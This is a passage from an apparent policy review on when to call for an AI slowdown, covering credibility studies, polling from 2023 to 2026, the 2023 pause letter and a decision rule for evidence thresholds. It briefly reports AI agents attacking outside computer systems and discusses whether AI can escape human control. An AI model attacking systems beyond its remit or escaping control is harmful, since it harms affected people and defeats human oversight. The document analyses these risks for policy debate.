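The experiments suggest that advocates should state odds, though doing so may help them less than it helped the computer aid. "I think there is a 10 percent chance of this within five years" is easier to reconcile with five uneventful years than "this is coming." But the probabilities in both experiments were accurate, and players could check them against dozens of outcomes. Nobody can do that with one person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.

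### Experts who take sides

Even if no forecast fails, listeners may start to see an AI researcher who calls for a slowdown as a campaigner rather than a scientist.

In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed each of 1,235 US adults one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist. The statements ranged from only reporting information to endorsing particular policies. The scientist's credibility stayed high for five of the six, including a call to limit carbon dioxide from power plants. It fell only when he called for building more nuclear power plants. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly between the six versions.

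So advocacy did little harm in itself, and any harm depended on the policy. The experiment can't show why nuclear power was different. People may have disliked the policy, or they may have been surprised that a climate scientist supported it.

The audience probably determines which of the two policies an AI slowdown resembles. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a 2023 US survey and found broad support for regulating AI. People who saw more risk in AI, or who trusted the government more, were more likely to favour slowing its development or banning some systems. Those who trusted AI companies were less likely to. A scientist who calls for a slowdown may therefore keep the trust of most of the public, but could lose standing with the people who run, fund or admire the companies, who have considerable influence over whether a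 slowdown happens.

In a later experiment, the loss of trust was almost entirely on one political side. The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president in 2020. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, told some of more than 4,000 Americans about the endorsement. Donald Trump's supporters who were told trusted *Nature* much less, asked for fewer of its articles on vaccines when offered them, and had less trust in scientists in general. Biden's supporters hardly changed their view. Endorsing a candidate is far more partisan than endorsing a pause, so this is close to a worst case. The result would become a better guide to the effects of endorsing a pause if one American party adopted the pause as its own.

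Both experiments measured reactions within minutes of a single message. The climate scientist in the first had made no prediction that could turn out wrong, so neither experiment tested reactions to someone who takes a side and turns out to be early.

### Whether extreme demands help moderates

The best-known experiment on radical flanks gives campaigners for a pause less support than they might hope.

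Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate. Participants read about a moderate group, and the experimenters separately varied what they learned about the tactics and demands of a more radical group in the same movement. When the radical group used tactics such as destroying property, participants saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more. A more radical agenda alone had none of these effects.

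If that carries over to AI, a group that peacefully calls for a complete halt is unlikely to make a slowdown more popular just by asking for more, though its demand may still persuade people directly. The result is also not an argument for breaking things, because the gain went to the moderates rather than the group that did the damage. The experiments also did not measure arrests, injuries or a government's response.

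A field study found a similar pattern. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Ostarek and colleagues compared surveys of the same people before and after. Those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The study had no comparison group that the protest hadn't reached, so other news that month could have contributed. Friends of the Earth was also already a household name after decades of work, while few AI safety groups could count on an annoyed public knowing of a moderate alternative.

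### Messages about AI

Critics of warnings about extinction have long argued that they distract people from harms AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 people, they showed participants news headlines about catastrophic risk, present-day harms or AI's benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms, which remained the larger concern. This removes one reason for keeping quiet, but it doesn't show that worried people will support a slowdown or think well of the people who warned them.

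In a smaller study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, the MIRI president, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised objections with him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

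The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly bad and permanent, rose from 50 to 70 percent. That overstates the change, because respondents chose between seven ranges and the median moved up by only one. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of respondents did not change their answer.

Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, nobody raised it and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to say much about experts in general, but a call for a slowdown that persuades newcomers may not persuade experts.

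Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with professional or graduate-level experience of AI, about a tenth of those he had invited. More than three-quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent thought that people generally overstate those risks. The least concerned were the least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety. Field takes this as a reason to explain those ideas better, but it could equally be that people who are already worried go and read about them.

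The Harvard study had no control group, and its audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some attendees may also have felt pressure to give the speaker the answer he wanted, although the survey was anonymous. The speaker was also one of the two people who wrote up the results.

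None of the studies described here measured lasting trust in someone who had called for an AI slowdown. Kestin and Soares did not ask whether the audience trusted Soares more or less afterwards, or whether it wanted AI development to slow down. Hoes and Gilardi did not test a demand for a pause. To measure lasting trust, researchers would have to question the same people when the call was made, after a few uneventful years, and when the caller asked for something new.

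## What happened to those who called early

Nobody ran such a study on the best-known early call, the open letter of March 2023. But its supporters and critics have left a public record, and pollsters have kept asking Americans about AI.

### What the signatories asked for and predicted

The Future of Life Institute published the letter eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories wanted all the main developers to join the six-month pause on training anything more powerful, publicly and verifiably, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit. Work on making existing models safer and more accurate would continue.

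The signatories predicted very little. Their most alarming lines are questions, such as whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and they gave no date for any disaster. Their firmest claims were about 2023. They said that AI systems were becoming competitive with people at general tasks and that not even their makers could reliably control them. Still, people who demand an immediate stop can sound as if they expect trouble soon.

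The Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories includes Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Elon Musk and three researchers at DeepMind. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, emailed 143 early signatories, heard back from 37 and interviewed 21. When they signed, almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of it.

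They signed the letter because they wanted developers, regulators and the public to pay attention. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, said that regulators would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious.

The letter didn't bring about the general pause it demanded, though it did much better at getting attention. But a critic could fairly object that when experts sign a demand they don't expect to be met, or don't fully support, it becomes harder to know what experts think. Leahy and Gabe objected to people who asked for less than they believed in, whereas some of these signatories asked for more.

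### What critics said in 2023 and in 2026

The first critics objected to the call for reasons other than its timing, and their objections would have applied just as well if the danger had been close. Birchler (2023), in *That "Let's Pause AI" Letter is a Mess*, quoted one who called the letter "essentially misdirection" because it drew attention to hypothetical harms. That September, the AI researcher Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argued that the world was unlikely ever to achieve a pause that did what its advocates wanted. Belrose also thought a successful pause would do more harm than good, because the global institutions needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

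By June 2026, critics could also point to the time that had passed since the early warnings. When Anthropic asked for the option to pause, the Internet Governance Project responded by recalling the 2023 letter and noting that "humans are still around". It added that most people who had warned of extinction now warned that AI would take every job, although US unemployment was only 4.3 percent.

This is the clearest example of someone using the quiet years against a new call, but the argument is weak. The 2023 signatories had not said that humanity would be gone by 2026, and the best-known pessimists were still talking about extinction, as Soares and Yudkowsky's book shows. The Internet Governance Project had also opposed a pause long before June, because it thought rival governments would never trust each other enough to keep to one. The quiet years gave it another argument, but there is no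 sign that they led anyone who had trusted the early callers to stop listening.

A better example of lost trust comes from the blogger manton (2026), who in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* found Anthropic's June article fascinating but wasn't sure how seriously to take the part about a pause. The same people had raised the alarm about GPT-2 in 2019, and that model now looks harmless to the blogger. The blogger was still open to persuasion, adding that maybe they're right this time. Seven years later, the GPT-2 warning still made this reader trust Clark and his colleagues somewhat less, though this is one blogger, and the warning was not the 2023 letter.

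There has been a political backlash, but the evidence does not prove that early callers caused it. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Later that year David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said in a public argument with Clark that Anthropic's safety campaigning was hurting American start-ups. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that President Trump opposes slowing down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. He could hold that view even if nobody had called for a slowdown early.

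Amodei put some of the blame on those who called early. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, he wrote that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that a backlash was inevitable. He described their way of thinking as "quasi-religious". The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called this a false narrative that lowered the standing of anyone much more worried than Amodei, and complained that the essay did not engage with their arguments. Amodei offered an impression rather than data, and he had a reason to want to look moderate. But his essay shows that possible allies may publicly keep their distance from people who call early.

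### Company leaders and staff who came round

Eight months later Amodei was himself asking the industry to slow down. The change had begun in July, with the employees' letter asking for the tools to pace AI development. Amodei signed it, and so did Clark, who had opposed a temporary worldwide shutdown two years earlier. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former head of mission alignment, also signed, and Anthropic endorsed the letter as a company.

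Altman agreed with Amodei's September essay within hours, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed its general direction, according to Ya Libnan's reprint of Axios. By late November, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought that their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. Some wanted to stop training new ones.

These people would probably have been more reluctant to endorse a slowdown publicly if the 2023 letter had discredited the idea. Bengio's reputation does not seem to have suffered either, since he went on to chair the International AI Safety Report.

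It is much less clear that the early callers persuaded anyone. In a January essay quoted by a commenter on *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm*, Amodei said that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". In September he said that two things had convinced him: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems in July. He did not credit the 2023 letter, and still thought that a pause at that time would have made little sense.

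Some campaigners also deny that the companies now agree with the early callers. In *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, Amadori mentions that colleagues at ControlAI published a piece titled *Anthropic did not call for a pause*. Amadori thought another of Amodei's policy essays failed to address catastrophic risk, because the world needs to restrict the development of powerful AI and not only its deployment. For someone with that view, the events of 2026 delivered only a small part of what the early callers wanted.

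### Polls from 2023 to 2026

Pollsters rarely ask whether people trust those who call for a slowdown. Polls can show whether the public has grown tired of the subject if the same pollster has asked the same question more than once.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and 2026. Quinnipiac University has repeatedly asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In March 2026, 55 percent said it would, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). That share had barely changed by September. The Pew Research Center asks whether people are more concerned than excited about AI. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) includes Pew's latest result in a comparison of five surveys.

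| Question | Earlier answer | Latest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Worried that AI could end humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) |
| Worried that AI could end humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% (April 2025) | 53% (September 2026) |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 52% (August 2023) | 52% (2026) |

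None of these figures fell by more than a point, so there is no sign that the public has tired of warnings. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* similarly reports that between 2020 and 2026 a growing share of Americans saw AI as a risk to their quality of life and a shrinking share saw it as a benefit.

But fear of extinction hardly changed among conservatives, who went from slightly more worried than liberals in 2023 to 17 points less worried by 2026. The early calls therefore do not seem to have turned conservatives against the idea, although without the backlash their worry might have risen like everyone else's. The split also appears in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

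Many worried people also give the subject little thought. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. A politician who ignores a call for a slowdown can therefore expect to lose few votes over it.

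The polls from September 2026 are the most encouraging for advocates of a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 47 percent of respondents wanted to slow development, and another 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. Sixty-four percent, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, said AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent said too slowly.

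These answers came within weeks of Amodei's essay and amid news about rogue AI agents, so they may reflect that autumn's events more than anything campaigners did in 2023. The Quinnipiac University Poll also found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In 2023, 76 percent of voters told the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. The two questions differ too much to measure a trend, but most Americans seem to have shared the basic fear before any of the large AI companies asked to slow down.

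### Distrust of the person giving the warning

In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, who were by then giving the loudest warnings. This is a different problem from losing credibility through false alarms, because people who suspect a speaker's motives may discount the warning whenever it comes.

Anthropic's timing in June 2026 invited that suspicion. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the company confidentially filed to go public on 1 June, published its call on 4 June and released two new models on 9 June. The filing came shortly after a funding round that valued the company at $965 billion. The statistics that Anthropic presented as a warning, such as the share of its code that Claude writes, could also impress investors. Nolan adds that in February Anthropic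 had dropped a promise never to train a model without guaranteeing in advance that its safeguards were adequate.

manton noticed a simpler motive. If every company paused, Anthropic would keep earning billions of dollars from its existing models while its rivals lost their chance to catch up. Altman had already described Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing", though by September he was agreeing with Amodei. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the June report a "bait and switch", because its evidence was mostly about coding tools under human supervision. Marcus had signed the 2023 letter. His criticism is a reminder that people can want AI to slow down and still reject a particular company's reasons.

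Sacks has made the most persistent accusation, suggesting in June that Anthropic was using talk of danger to get rules that would hold back cheaper, open-source competitors. In November he said that the cost of complying with Amodei's plan would be manageable for a big lab with a single family of models, but not for the many small custom models that businesses use. Anthropic rejects the charge of regulatory capture. Responding to Sacks's November argument, Axios noted that safety advocates have long seen risks in smaller models too, especially ones anybody can download and modify.

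Sacks fears that the government will regulate too much, but Karpf wants it to take control of the rules away from the industry. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He also doubts that outside evaluators working inside Anthropic would stay independent. If Anthropic's funders paid them as much as Anthropic pays its own staff, they would depend on the company, and if they earned much less, they would soon apply for jobs there. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

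In November Amodei replied to such doubts by saying that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. He described steps it had taken without waiting for a law, including the six-week delay to its next model. He also asked Congress to make audits and embedded evaluators compulsory, and suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. These measures would provide some of the enforcement Karpf wanted, although an AI company would still be helping to write the rules. A delay is better evidence of sincerity than an essay because the company has to give something up, but outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up.

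Amodei waited more than three years longer than the 2023 signatories, until he had evidence he considered strong, and Sacks still accused him of regulatory capture. Staying quiet to save credibility probably won't help much with listeners like Sacks.

### Whether 2023 was the easier moment

Nobody can know what 2026 would have looked like without the 2023 letter. The share of people Pew found to be more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. The letter appeared during that period, but so did GPT-4, and millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time. Reiner told Struckman and Kupiec that he thought the companies had slowed down after the letter, but admitted that it was "impossible to know". Those who think the letter wasted credibility have the same difficulty, because they would need to know how Sacks, Trump and voters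 would have reacted to the calls of 2026 if there had been no earlier ones.

Some people think 2023 was the best political chance for a pause, and that those who held back missed it. Polls give this view some support, because fear of AI did not yet divide liberals from conservatives. The companies also had less money at stake, and no president had publicly opposed a slowdown.

Others in AI safety doubt that anyone could have organised a sudden pause in 2023, and some think political support for slowing AI is now about as strong as they expected, or a little stronger. The signatories' own low expectations support this doubt, since signatories had more reason than most people to be hopeful. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also not asked for a slowdown in 2023. On this view, campaigners would have done better to pursue measures that slow AI gradually, such as making developers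 legally liable for the harm their systems cause. One advocate who holds this view would still have supported a short pause in 2023, because a first pause would have made later ones more likely.

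## Deciding how strong the evidence must be

People could reasonably sign the 2023 letter without being certain of a catastrophe, as long as they thought one likely enough to outweigh the harm of a false alarm, meaning a call made when the danger is absent or far off. A short calculation shows how likely a catastrophe must be. Its values, like those in the later worked examples, are illustrative.

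### The decision rule

Let p be the probability that the danger is real and near. Let B be the net benefit of calling for a slowdown if it is, and C the harm done by calling if it isn't. B and C can be in any common unit. C includes the trust the caller will have lost by the next call. If companies or governments act on the call, C also includes the harm from delaying medicines and other benefits of AI.

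The expected gain from calling is p × B, and the expected loss is (1 − p) × C. Calling is worthwhile when the gain is larger:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging this gives the probability above which the advocate should call:

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose B is 100 units. If a false alarm does 5 units of harm, the bar is 5/105, or about 5 percent. If it does 50, the bar is 50/150, or about 33 percent. Someone who puts p at 10 percent should call for a slowdown in the first case but not the second.

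The loss from an unnecessary measure depends heavily on what the advocate asks for. Companies lose a little time if they needlessly register their largest models with a government, but far more if they needlessly halt their biggest training runs. So an advocate can reasonably demand registration today but wait for stronger evidence before calling for a halt.

By the same rule, a critic who refuses to support a slowdown until p reaches 95 percent is treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as missing the benefit of a correct call. Belrose's fear that the institutions enforcing a pause could become a permanent tyranny might justify a threshold that high. Anyone who demands near certainty without a comparable fear is probably asking for too much evidence.

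The weak point in this reasoning is the estimate of p, the probability of the danger. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes two Princeton researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider such estimates meaningless because there is no past data to calibrate them. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who gives p to a decimal place. But advocates who refuse to estimate p still have to decide whether to call for a slowdown, and either choice implies a view about p. They can at least work out how likely the danger must be to justify a call, then ask whether it seems clearly more or less likely than that.

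### What raises the bar

The basic rule assumes that whoever calls for a slowdown can do so again later, that people will act on the call, and that nobody learns anything by waiting. Dropping each assumption means the evidence must be stronger, sometimes much stronger.

| Situation (B = 100) | Bar if C = 5 | Bar if C = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 5% | 33% |
| The caller gets only one hearing | 31% | 47% |
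| A 10 percent chance that anyone acts | 33% | 83% |
| Conclusive evidence will arrive in six months | 14% | 63% |

The second row covers a case where a danger that is absent now has a 40 percent chance of appearing later, when a call would again be worth 100. An advocate who would be listened to only once and has already called loses an expected 0.4 × 100 = 40, which raises C from 5 to 45. This is a worst case. Trust in the people who called early, in 2023, doesn't seem to have run out after one call, since company leaders and staff were endorsing a slowdown three years later.

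Some opponents of an early pause argue instead that society will tolerate only one pause and should save it for when AI research is moving fastest. Others reply that a first pause would make a second easier, because governments would already have the institutions to run one and the public would have seen it work. Neither side has much evidence. A company pausing alone does face a limit, though, because pausing uses up its lead over its rivals. A company three months ahead would fall behind if it paused for three months twice.

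In the third row, B falls from 100 to 10 because the call will probably change nothing. All of C in that row is lost trust. If part of C were instead the harm done by a needless slowdown, that harm would also become less likely, and the bar would rise less. A call that nobody acts on can still be useful if it makes the next person more willing to speak. If that were worth 20 when the danger is real, B would be 30, and the bar for the call with the smaller C would drop from 33 percent to 14 percent.

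In the last row, waiting six months would show for certain whether the danger is real, but would cut the benefit of calling from 100 to 70. Waiting is then worth 70p, because the advocate never raises a false alarm. Calling now is worth 100p − C(1 − p). With C at 50, calling now is better only if p is above 62.5 percent. That threshold falls to 43 percent if waiting would reveal a real danger only half the time, and returns to 33 percent if waiting would reveal nothing.

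### Allowing for lead time

Lead time is the time between a call for a slowdown and the moment the slowdown takes effect. Suppose it is 12 months, and the capability that worries the advocate doubles every 4 months. The capability will double three times before the slowdown takes effect, so the trigger (the event or measurement that would justify a call) must be set at one eighth of the dangerous level.

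In general, the trigger belongs at 2^(−L/d) of the dangerous level, where L is the lead time and d is the doubling time.

| Lead time | Trigger if capability doubles every 4 months | Trigger if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 59% of the dangerous level | 77% |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 35% |
| 24 months | 1.6% | 12.5% |

Doubling times depend on the measure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. At that rate, task length doubles at least every seven or eight months, so a trigger with a 12-month lead time would have to be set at about a third of the dangerous level or lower. But their evidence stops in late 2025, and Amodei believes progress has sped up drastically since the summer of 2026.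 If the doubling time fell to 3 months, even a trigger at one eighth of the dangerous level would be too late, and it would have to be set at one sixteenth.

The lead time depends on the kind of slowdown the advocate wants. Restricting a release can be fairly simple. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, and had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models because they could attack computer systems. These requests needed no new law from Congress, but they didn't stop anyone from training the next model. A determined US government could probably also halt training at a few American companies quickly. An agreement with China, with some way to check that both sides were complying, would take much longer and so needs a much earlier trigger.

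A short pause doesn't remove this problem. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reported that Anthropic had asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve future ones. At one doubling every 4 months, the wait would cover half to three quarters of a doubling. Unless Congress extended it, it would end long before negotiators could finish an agreement that takes a year.

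The calculation assumes that capability grows smoothly and that somebody knows roughly where the dangerous level is. If either assumption is wrong, the trigger should be lower still. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* argues for an early pause partly because it leaves room for imperfect enforcement and for algorithmic breakthroughs, which are hard to regulate.

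However, models at one eighth of the dangerous level are clearly not yet dangerous. An advocate who sets the trigger that low to allow enough lead time will therefore look premature when they call for a slowdown, even if they turn out to be right.

### Whether clear evidence will ever come

Waiting is only worthwhile if better evidence is coming. Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that it isn't. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Yudkowsky expected people to keep disagreeing about how near AGI was until almost the moment it arrived.

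His argument starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough.

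Yudkowsky thinks people in this position mistake embarrassment for doubt. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false, yet people who ignore the smoke will leave when the alarm rings. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicted that AI would produce plenty of warning signs but never the equivalent of a fire alarm, because somebody could always explain away each new advance.

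Yudkowsky also thought experts would have little warning. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later the brothers flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky chose these cases because they support his point, and he accepts that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right. But he thinks a breakthrough fifty years away and one two years away feel much the same to the people working on it. One reader of his essay compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected wait is 20 more rolls.

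Advocates who hesitate to call for a slowdown can try a test from the essay, which is to imagine that everyone else shares their estimate of the danger and thinks a slowdown is the right response. If the hesitation disappears, it came from fear of other people's opinions and not from weak evidence.

The test is useful, but it suits the essay's subject better than it suits a call for a slowdown. Yudkowsky was urging people to start technical research on alignment, which they can do without anybody's agreement. Someone calling for a slowdown needs to persuade others. It isn't cowardly to take other people's opinions seriously in that case, because they affect both the chance that anyone will act and the trust the caller could lose.

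Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, replied that fire alarms don't work this way even for fires. In a filmed repeat of the experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room while a fire alarm rang. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited until someone in a vest told them to go.

Grace thinks concern usually grows as evidence accumulates, people discuss it, and a few brave people speak early despite the embarrassment. Worry about the ozone layer seems to have grown this way. A small group of scientists investigated, the US National Academy of Sciences concluded in 1976 that the evidence strongly supported their hypothesis, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. If Grace is right, early calls help produce the agreement that cautious people are waiting for.

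Her most practical point is that people build fire alarms. Somebody decides in advance how much smoke should trigger an evacuation, and can choose a cautious threshold without looking frightened. A person sitting in the smoke can make a similar conditional call by saying that they aren't very worried yet but will leave if the alarm rings. This answers part of Yudkowsky's argument, since people could agree on an alarm even if no event serves as one. He doubted that they would, and expected each person who proposed an alarm to propose a completely different one.

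The events of 2026 fit Grace's account somewhat better than Yudkowsky's. The heads of the leading companies now talk openly about the danger, most Americans say they are worried, and no single event persuaded everyone. But the warning signs are still open to dispute. The July attack by OpenAI's agents helped convince Amodei, though he conceded that it was easy to dismiss because no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Yudkowsky had also allowed that people might become more willing to voice their fears very shortly before the end, so he could say that 2026 fits his account too.

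### Planning for the shortest deadline

If nobody can tell how close the danger is, one response is to assume it is very close. PauseAI cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell for the principle that someone facing an uncertain deadline should act as if the shortest one applies.

Taken literally, this principle ignores both p and C. There is nearly always some small chance that the danger is only months away, so the principle could justify a pause in almost any year. It works better when acting early requires little sacrifice. Yudkowsky credits Russell with another example, in which astronomers spot aliens who will land in thirty years. People would start thinking about the landing that same day, but shutting down the economy for thirty years to prepare would be less wise.

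The decision rule keeps the sensible part of Russell's principle. An advocate who sees a 10 percent chance of a one-year deadline should act on it if a false alarm would do 5 units of harm, but not if it would do 50. PauseAI doesn't rely only on the principle. It also believes the chance of a catastrophe soon is already high enough to justify a pause.

The group also accepts that a pause could come too early and deprive people of some of the benefits of AI. It mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that fear of AI could one day make the whole technology taboo. Humanity might then face other catastrophes that AI could have helped to prevent, which would make C enormous. In response, PauseAI proposes stating from the start when development should resume, and restricting only the largest general models.

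### What the extra time would be for

B depends on what people do with the time a slowdown gains. Amodei's objection to the 2023 pause amounts to saying that B was very small then, because researchers had no good use for the time. If B is 5 instead of 100, even a call that costs only 5 is justified only when there is at least a 50 percent chance that the danger is real and near. He thinks research on current models makes B much larger, so under the same rule a much lower chance of danger would now justify a call.

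He thinks pacing would leave more time for public debate as well as research, and he wants society to have a say in how people use AI. His plan also relies on institutions that hardly exist yet. It includes the evaluators inside each company, whom he compares to the supervisors who work inside some banks. He also wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate with each other, and their governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He notes that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and will need government support, and that checking compliance abroad will be hard.

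If lawyers, diplomats and auditors had begun in 2023 to prepare for a slowdown, arranging one in 2026 would take less time, and the call for it could wait until the danger was closer. This is the best reply to Amodei, though it supports an early call for institutions more than an early pause. Officials can draft a treaty or train inspectors while development continues, but a pause would have given them more time to finish.

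Another argument for waiting is that a later pause would let researchers study more capable models. But a slowdown takes time to arrange, so even if somebody could identify the last safe moment, a slowdown arranged then would take effect too late.

Companies could also lose some of the safety gained in an early pause as soon as it ended. PauseAI points out that the performance per dollar of AI chips has been doubling about every two and a half years. If chip research continued through a ten-year pause, developers would end up with 16 times the performance per dollar and could suddenly train far more powerful models. The group therefore wants to pause relevant chip improvements too. At the same rate, chips would improve by only about 15 percent during the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter, so this objection is serious only for long pauses.

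### The evidence dilemma

Legislators have much the same problem as advocates, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects on society takes time to collect. Legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The dilemma affects the review itself. It was published in February 2026, used evidence published before December 2025, and concluded that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities to escape human control permanently. The attack by OpenAI's agents five months later doesn't prove that conclusion wrong, because people regained control. But the review came out too early to cover the attack, so a legislator relying on it would not have learned about the attack there.

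People who want stronger evidence before governments act have had some success. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he said the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues quote both statements to criticise them.

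Bommasani's group has a point under the decision rule. A highly committal policy does more damage if it turns out to be unnecessary, so C is larger and the bar for evidence should be higher. Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable, but they object that governments that demand too much of it before acting will never collect it.

Companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons to keep it private. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report on what went wrong. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. Tobacco companies spent years insisting that the science was too uncertain to act on.

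Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 researchers had company ties that the article did not originally disclose. The article later included a general note that several of the researchers had unlisted affiliations. These ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

The most useful part of Casper and colleagues' paper distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Process rules might require developers to register large models, report incidents or protect whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures. In February 2025 the United States had only one fully in place,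 a government institute for AI safety.

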